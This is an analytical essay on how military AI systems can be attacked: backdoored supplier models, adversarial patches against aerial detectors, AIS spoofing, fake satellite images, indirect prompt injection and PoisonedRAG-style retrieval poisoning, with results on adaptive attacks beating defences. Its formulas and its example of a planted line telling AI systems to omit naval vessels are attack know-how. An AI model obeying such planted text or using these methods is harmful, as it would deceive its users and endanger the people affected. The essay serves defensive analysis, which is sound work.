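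Most defence ministries would probably do a poor job of training their own models. A large developer can afford specialised security staff, and it has many customers who would notice a fault that affected them all. The Pentagon also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support secret projects, and in 2025 the US government authorised Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified information. A small country's ministry would struggle to apply that much scrutiny to its own work. It would also still need text, software libraries and chips from outside, so much of its exposure to outside sources would remain.

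Large suppliers also have serious security failures, however. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft then stopped the practice for Pentagon systems. An attack on such a company can also reach far more victims than an attack on one ministry.

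Despite these failures, large suppliers are probably better than most ministries at keeping intruders out of their computers. It is much less certain that they are better at keeping hidden behaviour out of their models. A security certificate for a cloud service covers access, storage and monitoring, so a secure server can still host a model with a backdoor. The Pentagon tests each new version of a model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Such tests should reveal a general decline in quality, but they would find a backdoor only if one of the prompts contained the trigger.

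## Objects, signals and published text that deployed systems take in

A model that passed every test before deployment can still fail afterwards, because an opponent controls some of its inputs. In what security researchers call evasion, an attacker alters what a deployed model observes so that it misses or misclassifies something, without changing the model or its training data. For the air force's drone, the attacker could repaint a launcher or forge a position signal. If a language model helps analysts interpret the drone's detections, the attacker could also publish a misleading article on a website the model reads.

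### Small changes and printed patterns

In training, the examples stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the parameters θ until the error is small. An attacker can do the reverse, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the input until the error is large. If x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is a change to its pixels, the attacker's problem is to

choose δ to maximise ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

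The limit ε keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example. An attacker with a copy of the model can use the same mathematics as in training to calculate which way to shift each pixel.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explained in 2014 why tiny changes to an image can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total will increase it by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.01, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real models are more complicated, but they respond to small changes enough like this sum for the attack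 to work.

Someone who can't break into the drone can't edit its pixels, however. They can only change the scene in front of the camera, for example by sticking a printed patch on a vehicle. The patch can have any colours, but its designer doesn't know from what distance, at what angle or in what light the drone will film it. The usual solution is to design a patch that works well on average over many simulated conditions. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, set up the problem roughly as follows:

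choose δ to minimise E[A(x′)], where x′ = x · (1 − m) + C(T(δ)) · m

δ is the patch and m marks where it appears in the image. T rotates and shrinks the patch to fit the view, and C simulates how printing changes its colours. A is small when the model fails to find the vehicle, and E is the average over many images and conditions. This is the formula for pasting in a backdoor trigger, except that the patch first goes through a simulated printer and camera. A pattern that works from only one angle gets a poor average, so the search discards it.

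Averaging can't help with detail that the camera never records. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a patch two metres wide is about 36 pixels across and detail smaller than 5.6 centimetres blurs away. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same patch would be about seven pixels across.

### Patches on car roofs

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the poisoning test on military vehicles, tested patches as camouflage in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020). Aircraft and ships are hard to hide under nets. The team found that a patch covering a small part of such an object could stop a detector from reporting the object, and called this a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. They tested the patches only digitally, by pasting them into existing images.

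Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed adversarial patterns in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs, or laid three long strips on the ground around a car, and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The roof patches lowered the detector's average confidence that an object was present to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level, depending on the car, the place and the light. The strips had worked better than roof patches in digital tests, but in the physical tests they lowered confidence only to 43 per cent of normal for one car and 75 per cent for another.

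The difference between 20 and 75 per cent matters because detectors ignore anything that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 goes undetected when its score falls to 20 per cent of that (0.18), but is still detected at 75 per cent (0.675). Du and colleagues also gave their attacker a complete copy of the detector and at least 500 photographs of the same street or car park for designing the patches.

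They compared the patched cars only with bare ones, so their filmed results don't show how much effect a meaningless pattern would have had. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a digital test that also included a random pattern. On a combined measure of finding and naming objects, the detector's score fell from 56.2 to 6.0 with a designed roof patch and to 20.0 with a random pattern of the same size. Woo and Lee credit the drop mainly to the design, but for the roof patch, the random pattern alone produced about 36 of the 50 points lost.

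Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of a same-sized control patch from every result, which left an attack success rate of at most 2.6 percentage points for the four detectors they tested. Models that label an image pixel by pixel were more vulnerable, and one of them lost 12 points. They then photographed printed decals and detected no effect, but this physical test was small. It could rule out a success rate above 13.3 per cent, but not the 12.1 per cent that their simulation predicted. A plain tarpaulin might hide a launcher from such detectors almost as well as an adversarial patch.

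### RAND's case that hiding is harder than it looks

The main sceptical study is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, December 2022), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US Defense Department systems than academic papers imply. In its scenario, the department searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, and uses software to sort the results. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset.

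They first asked how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of things such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier was right 73 per cent of the time. They then designed adversarial examples using different amounts of information about it.

| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
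|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who lacks a copy of the model trains a substitute, designs the attack against it and hopes that the attack transfers to the original. In this test it nearly always did. Zhang and colleagues say this is bad for the defender, though they warn that the margins will differ between systems. The attacker in this test could also change every pixel. The result still strengthens Herpig's argument in one respect, because if an air force adapts a public model with public data, its opponent can build a much closer substitute than it could for a system developed in secret.

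The patches worked much less well in a physical test than in digital form, where they had reduced detection almost to zero. The RAND team attached patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove around a property in the California desert. At about 100 feet, the patches confused the detectors, for example by making them report the Jeep as two objects. At greater heights, the camera could not make out the pattern and the patches had no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at real surveillance distances, which could be 250 kilometres. An army could paint a patch that size beside a fixed installation but not on a truck.

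Some of the same researchers described the Jeep experiment more technically in Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues' *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", which goes further than the report's own account of what happened at 100 feet. They also acknowledged that they hadn't explored the possible settings systematically and had judged some results by eye. Two of the detectors were not designed for desert scenes, and one of these often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch.

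Du and colleagues' patches had worked from 40 and 60 metres, both higher than 100 feet (about 30 metres). This is probably because they designed their patches for the exact places where they filmed, whereas the RAND team used existing aerial and satellite pictures taken under noticeably different conditions. An army protecting its own base could photograph it as often as it liked, so it is reasonable to assume that it would have pictures of the site. It is much less reasonable to assume that it has the enemy's detector.

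Zhang and colleagues also argue that video helps the defender. Even if a patch fooled the detector in 99 per cent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still produce a correct detection every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to track a vehicle. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

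Researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots in radar images. Placing one on each vehicle reduced a detector's score from 57 to 32, while scattering them at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 56. A cluster of bright spots would also draw attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

The intercepted communications were recordings of people speaking Mandarin. A speaker-recognition system identified the speaker correctly 82 per cent of the time. A sophisticated attack, which adds static too faint for a listener to notice, lowered this to 70 per cent. Adding ordinary static lowered it to 56 per cent, and reducing the sampling rate by a tenth lowered it to 32 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sophisticated attack was designed to defeat transcription, not speaker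 recognition. Zhang and colleagues also mention a newer attack that fooled speaker recognition in 70 to 100 per cent of trials when played through the air in a laboratory.

They expect that combining several kinds of sensor would make hiding even harder, since a printed patch doesn't fool radar, but they don't think a simple majority vote among the sensors is enough. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, two of its three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly. The software also discarded its record of her movements each time it reclassified her.

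Other work supports RAND's view that attackers usually have easier options. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than adversarial examples, and a National Academies report on AI testing for the US Air Force (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. Both arguments concern an attacker who might get into the network, but Herpig was writing about one who can't and so doesn't have the easier option.

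The study's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues examined only attempts to hide things. They left out decoys, which make a system report things that aren't there. They also left out attacks that reach the system digitally, on the grounds that these require a cyberattack first. In 2022 that was a sensible limit for a study of cameras, radars and radios.

### Tyres on bombers

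In 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres on the wings of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 Air Base, which Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked. DroneXL (2024) reported that by October 2024, Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing. Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac and repainted some of its Black Sea warships in dark colours that broke up their silhouettes.

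Photographs show tyres on the wings of Russian aircraft, but their purpose has to be inferred because Russia has never explained them, as SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out. Some observers thought they might protect the wings against small drones. The best evidence for a different purpose comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes her as saying in 2024 that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings. She called this a classic unclassified example, but didn't say which models she meant or how often they failed.

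Even if the tyres confuse incoming weapons, those weapons may not use machine learning. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine was receiving or developing cruise missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures. Engineers built such missiles long before today's neural networks. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared outline and so spoil the match. That would be indirect interference, but we would learn little from it about the weaknesses of trained models. Nobody has published a count of missiles or drones that missed because of tyres or paint.

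Still, the episode fits RAND's prediction that armies would prefer cheap, simple methods. A ground crew can put tyres on a wing without a copy of the enemy's model or any mathematics. If the model was trained on photographs of bare bombers, an unusual covering may be enough to mislead it.

Moore was more worried about how slowly her own side could respond. Zhang and colleagues had written that updating a model against a known attack is often trivial. Moore described a user who notices the tyres on the wings, labels new pictures and waits six months for a retrained model. The day after it arrives, the enemy puts something else on the wings. Both may be right, since retraining can take hours while collecting, labelling and approving the data takes months.

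Decoys have to resemble a specific object, so RAND's finding that hiding is difficult doesn't apply to them. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone by itself. He wanted decoys that also imitate a real aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it. These are more expensive, but an enemy who fires at one wastes an expensive missile.

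The range at which weapons use machine vision has also changed since the RAND study. Zhang and colleagues mainly considered long-range surveillance, where patches are too small to see. In Ukraine, AI-assisted targeting has been spreading to simple, cheap weapons that fly up to their targets. A pattern that is invisible from 250 kilometres fills much of the picture in the last seconds of such a flight. Published experiments haven't tested whether it would still mislead the weapon at that point, when the weapon may already have locked on.

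### Forged positions

Large ships must carry the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's name, position, speed and course by radio so that other ships can avoid it. Shore stations and satellites collect these broadcasts, and companies turn them into live maps that navies, insurers and journalists use. The designers wanted every ship to be able to read every message and did not require proof of who sent it, so a receiver accepts any message in the right format.

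In February 2021 nine Swedish navy vessels appeared on ship-tracking maps as if on manoeuvres. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false, according to *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* by Global Fishing Watch, an environmental organisation that tracks ships. The organisation then searched its records for the same pattern of broadcasts and found it in the tracks of nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels. It confirmed false positions for 15 of them, from seven countries.

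The fake voyages included one by the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and its escorts. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) reported that some tracks approached foreign naval bases or entered disputed waters. Bjorn Bergman, the analyst who found the tracks, said in an interview carried by KENW (2021) that many placed Western warships in the contested waters around Crimea, and that somebody had worked hard to make them plausible. Nobody has proved who faked them, although some analysts suspected Russia.

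All the false positions came from receivers on shore, while satellites recorded the ships' true positions, according to Engadget. This is consistent with someone feeding invented messages into the network that collects the shore data, without a transmitter near the ships, but doesn't prove it. Merchant ships also falsify their own broadcasts. Global Fishing Watch found that four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea in early 2023 while they were hundreds of miles away.

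A ship can also broadcast a false position without meaning to, because AIS usually relies on satellite navigation. A navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and converts each delay into a distance:

distance = speed of light × (time received − time sent)

In satellite navigation, a timing error of a millionth of a second shifts the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. The format of civilian signals is public, and the signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can therefore imitate them with slightly different timing, and the receiver will calculate the wrong position without any sign of a fault. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, but civilian ships and many cheap drones can't.

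Bergman described a possible case of such interference in *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes*. Ships thousands of miles away appeared to be sailing in circles over a headland near San Francisco. He considered whether this was deliberate, but the wrong positions alone aren't enough to tell, since faulty equipment might also produce them.

The false warships are better evidence for Herpig's argument than most laboratory experiments, because somebody outside these navies actually and repeatedly changed what tracking systems displayed for about a year. The navies knew where their own ships were. The danger was that another country's officers would believe the false positions, but no public account describes an armed force that did. The cases also don't show that the tracks misled a trained model, though a program that learns normal shipping patterns from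 AIS data would presumably take in the false tracks along with the real ones.

### Satellite pictures of damage

During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on the social network X, supposedly showing an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. The second image was an AI-generated fake, as Chopra (2026) reported in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*.

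The first picture was a real image of a different country. Fact-checkers at DW matched it, down to the positions of the parked vehicles, to a Google Earth image of the American naval base in Bahrain from February 2025. The forger had apparently given this image to a generator and asked it to add damage. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* adds that Google's detection tool found in the result the invisible watermark that Google's image generators leave in their output.

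Iran had attacked both places. Real satellite pictures showed damage at the base in Bahrain, and Al Jazeera had reported two missiles hitting Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. The fake was harder to dismiss because an analyst who had heard about the attacks would expect to see damage. According to Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*, a generated picture of a ruined American base in Kuwait also spread in April, two days after CBS News reported that an Iranian attack had injured 15 Americans.

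One of the fakes seemed to show that American jets had bombed aircraft Iran had painted on the ground. Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, traced it to Google's AI tools. The strike never happened, but an air force that believed the picture might have concluded that painted decoys work.

Forgers don't need an image generator. Some of the pictures were real satellite images with damage added by hand, an expert told AFP in a story carried by NDTV. The imaging company Vantor exposed several fakes by comparing them with its own photographs. Such comparisons became harder for everyone else when Planet Labs, another large supplier, held back its high-resolution images of the region for two weeks, as Hvylya reported, citing The Economist.

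These pictures circulated on social media and seem to have been meant for the public. An air force that buys images directly from Vantor or Planet wouldn't receive them, and nothing suggests that any of them entered a targeting system. They are a more direct threat to intelligence staff who use software to collect and summarise what people post online. That software takes in the fake image with its caption, and often dozens of articles that repeat the caption's claim.

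### Instructions and falsehoods in text

A language model reads the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it is given as a single sequence of text. Developers train models to give the rules and the request priority, but nothing in the design guarantees that a model will treat a sentence from a web page only as information. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document that a model may later read. For example, an analyst might ask an assistant to summarise news about a port, and one of the articles might contain a line telling AI systems to leave out any mention of naval vessels. If the model follows that instruction, the analyst gets a fluent summary that omits the vessels.

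An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Many assistants first search a collection of documents and then answer from what they find. A common method turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, q and d, and selects the documents with the highest similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The attacker writes a document that closely resembles the expected question and contains a false answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five such texts for each targeted question to collections of millions of documents, and the models returned the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time. Unlike poisoned training data, the false document takes effect as soon as the system can retrieve it. But the attacker must guess the question, and a good model may detect the contradiction if it also retrieves accurate documents.

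Researchers have measured prompt injection much more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models that were using tools, writing software or operating a computer. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have since repeated the contest several times with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart as partners.

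Low rates are less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5 per cent and 200 attempts, this comes to 63 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would reach 79 per cent after eight tries, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent after 200. Some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

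Newer models resist attacks better. In coding tasks, 0.41 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, compared with 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also reported that Fable 5's sister model, Claude Mythos 5, had the best result so far on an outside test by Gray Swan, the company that runs the contest.

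The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, found that injections succeeded an average of 19.6 per cent of the time across models that included older and smaller ones. Injections also made models worse at their ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, completed 77.5 per cent of its tasks without an attack and 62.6 per cent when the documents contained injections. An armed force that runs a modest open-weight model on its own computers to avoid depending on a supplier may be giving up some protection against hostile text.

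### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have proposed many ways to block injections, and most did very well in their first tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences, some against injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence. In the automated versions, a program repeatedly generates candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, and revises the best ones.

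The table gives some results for defences against injection. In tests with a fixed list of attacks, as few as 1 or 2 per cent had succeeded against the first three defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
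| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice, once without the user's request, and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and on a selected set of tasks and defences they collectively found a successful attack in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required, so they are difficult to filter without also blocking harmless documents.

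This is strong evidence that developers shouldn't trust a defence that has faced only old attacks. The 95 per cent success rate may not apply to real attackers, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and let them see the result of each attempt, sometimes including a detector's confidence score. Someone who publishes an article in the hope that an enemy's intelligence software will read it usually gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers, as one layer of defence among several.

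The attacker might still get feedback by practising on the public versions of the models that the Pentagon offers on GenAI.mil, which anyone can use. An injection that works on the public version may also work on the military one. Attacks on a substitute classifier transferred in RAND's experiment, and some strategies in the contest worked across 21 of its 41 tasks and on several families of models. But the attacker can't copy the military system's instructions, filters and document collections, and any of these could make a rehearsed attack fail.

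Text also avoids the two obstacles that made RAND sceptical. A patch loses detail when it is printed and viewed by a distant camera, but a sentence on a web page arrives exactly as written. RAND had also assumed that an attacker would have to break into a network to deliver anything digitally, but a system that reads the open internet collects the attacker's text by itself. However, contestants and researchers were trying to make a model take a definite action, such as sending out private data or deleting a file, so they could see at once whether an attack had worked. They didn't measure how often hostile text can make a model leave one ship out of a summary, which would be harder for an attacker to confirm and probably more useful in a war.

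## How an altered input becomes a military effect

A hidden instruction that makes a language model leave a ship out of its summary has no military effect if an officer sees the ship on radar and acts on that instead. The third premise of Herpig's argument, that some alterations survive and help the attacker, therefore holds only if some alterations both fool a model and change what people or machines do.

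The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how a hypothetical system that learns to identify enemy armoured vehicles is vulnerable in different ways during development, testing, operation and maintenance. An attacker who poisons the data during development needs the effect to last through all the later stages.

### From a doctored photograph to a missed launcher

Suppose an opponent wants the air force's drone to overlook launchers with a certain marking, and offers doctored photographs for sale. The table lists the steps this attack depends on, with the probability that each succeeds if all the earlier ones have. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the calculation.

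| Link | What has to happen | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The air force buys the collection | 0.3 |
| Filtering | Its checks on new data miss the doctored pictures | 0.5 |
| Later training | The hidden behaviour survives retraining | 0.4 |
| Trigger | The drone films a launcher with the marking | 0.3 |
| Output | The model fails to report the launcher | 1 |
| Human review | Analysts don't spot the launcher either | 0.5 |
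| Action | The air force leaves alone a launcher it would have struck | 1 |

The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009, or 0.9 per cent

Setting the output and action links to 1 favours the attacker. If each were 0.8, the result would fall to about 0.6 per cent. The attacker also can't easily improve every link at once, because alterations subtle enough to pass the filter may be too weak to survive retraining.

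Other kinds of interference involve fewer steps. A false document that a language model retrieves while answering a question doesn't have to survive retraining or wait for a trigger, so with the other numbers unchanged it would succeed 7.5 per cent of the time. Some interference also doesn't depend on anyone buying the altered item. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar, ship-position broadcasts and social media posts. Forged positions and fake pictures could presumably reach a system like this directly.

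Wood and colleagues' main argument is that a criticism of one military AI system may not apply to another. The chain from altered input to military effect supports this, because its links differ between systems. An analyst reviews the drone's detections, but no human reviews those of a weapon that steers itself through the last seconds of its flight.

### A hundred attempts

An attacker with a 0.9 per cent chance of success might simply try again. If 100 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

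1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60 per cent. But if the air force's filter catches one doctored collection, it will probably catch another that the attacker doctored in the same way. The same engineers retrain the model each time, and the same analysts look at the images. In the extreme case, only the purchase varies from one attempt to the next, and the other links always turn out the same way. The chance of any success then can't exceed 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, which is 3 per cent, however many collections the attacker offers.

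Attempts can also affect each other's chances of success. Several collections with the same trigger may together contain enough examples to teach the model, even if no single one does. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, for instance, failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. But if the air force discovers one doctored collection, it will look for more and probably stop buying from that seller. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker would achieve, and the true figure could be much lower.

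### Shared sources and dormant triggers

One poisoned item can do far more damage if many systems depend on it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes military decision-support systems as software that gathers data of all kinds into a knowledge base and shares it among users. The data can include social media posts, other internet material and information bought from companies. Maven, one such system, had 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it. The commands don't necessarily all work from the same data, but the Pentagon clearly wants them to share more of it.

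When systems share data, a model and reviewers, the average number of failures stays the same, but the failures happen together. Suppose 100 systems each have a 0.9 per cent chance of failing because of poisoned data. On average, 0.9 of them will fail. If each system has its own data, model and reviewers, almost certainly no more than five will fail. If they share everything, there is a 99.1 per cent chance that none fails and a 0.9 per cent chance that all 100 do. An armed force could cope with the first situation much more easily than with the second.

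Each flight is another chance to trigger a dormant backdoor. If the drone has a 1 per cent chance of filming the marking on any one flight, its chance of filming it at least once is about 30 per cent over 36 flights and 87 per cent over 200. The whole chain's chance of success therefore rises from about 0.9 per cent over 36 flights to 2.6 per cent over 200. However, engineers may remove the backdoor behaviour each time they retrain the model.

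In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of a more dangerous backdoor, one that makes a model target allied forces. They consider it plausible that such hidden behaviour could affect military systems.

### Errors that pass between systems

If the drone misses a launcher, the analyst's map shows empty ground, and any other software that reads the map will work from the same mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a system that would plan ammunition deliveries to artillery units. It would use the planned targets and the enemy's situation to forecast what each unit needs, and Maven could supply these forecasts. If a forecast left out a hidden group of launchers, a unit could be left without enough missiles, even if somebody later found the launchers. The two researchers also want software to draw up the daily orders for air missions almost automatically. Neither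 system exists yet in the form they propose, but each would let an early error spread into other plans.

Officers may also mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose the drone and a second system each miss a launcher 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If the second system relies only on the drone's reports, both will miss it 10 per cent of the time, and their agreement adds no information.

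Separating the systems would stop corrections from spreading as well as errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a single shared source of data to eliminate many mistakes staff now make when copying figures between spreadsheets. In the Iran war, more than 150 people may have died because a correction never reached the right database.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

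In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), investigators blamed outdated intelligence, satellite images that staff had been slow to update and excessive trust in AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that intelligence staff had identified the site as military years earlier, but that by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. It said American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

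Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but a spokesperson for Palantir said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

In the Minab case, a false record stayed in use, the people who reviewed the target didn't catch it, and it led to a strike. A record planted by an enemy would have to go through the same steps. Nobody is known to have tampered with the Minab record, so this wasn't indirect interference. The case is evidence about these last steps, but not about how easily an outsider could complete the first ones.

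How much the software contributed is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true. Armed forces also made such mistakes before they had Maven. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The inquiry named staffing cuts as another cause of the Minab error, so over-reliance on AI does not explain all of it.

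### How well people catch wrong advice

O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that American and Israeli forces, with help from Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

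The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps showed in 2022 that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. If 20 people had each worked one 12-hour shift to handle all 1,000 targets, each target would have received an average of about 14 minutes of one person's time. The real staff was surely larger, and planners must have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The pressure may increase later. A former senior military official said in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* that after about two weeks a force is working through its prepared list, and commanders start demanding new targets.

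Recent experiments suggest that language models encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Wharton researchers found that people using the models spent less and less time checking answers and relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, a pattern the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's default replies made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Both studies, which Washington Technology describes, were about general users. Trained analysts might do better, although being tired and having to act before a target moves might make them do worse.

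For the drone's chain, the useful figure would be the proportion of wrong outputs that reviewers miss. Calculating it requires both the number of bad targets reviewers rejected and the number they approved. Public accounts of the Iran war give neither, so the probability of 0.5 in the table remains a guess.

It may also be too optimistic about reviewers, because they can check what a system reports much more easily than what it leaves out. Before the Minab strike, somebody could have looked at a recent picture of the proposed target. But a launcher that the drone overlooks never appears on a list of targets, so an analyst would have to find it by searching the original images, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the related argument that a decision-support system has already shaped the choice by the time a human authorises the use of force.

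Reviewers get only limited help from the software in deciding when to doubt it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that officers may check less if they believe the system already cross-checks everything. China's armed forces are trying to train this habit out of their commanders. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), writers in the official newspaper *PLA Daily* want exercises to include deception so that officers practise recognising and overriding bad advice.

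### Why an attacker can't count on the result

Other sensors can stop the attempt even if the model and the analysts both fail. If a radar independently detects the launcher 80 per cent of the time, the probability of success falls from 0.9 per cent to 0.18 per cent, because the radar must also miss the launcher. This is one reason RAND's researchers expected hiding from the US military to be difficult.

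The attacker also usually can't tell whether poisoning the photographs worked. If a launcher with the marking survives a week at the front, the drone may have overlooked it or never flown there, or the air force may have preferred another target. A general who needs to move launchers past the drone on a particular night would be foolish to rely on photographs poisoned two years earlier. Conti suggests combining poisoning with camouflage, decoys and other deception, which seems more realistic.

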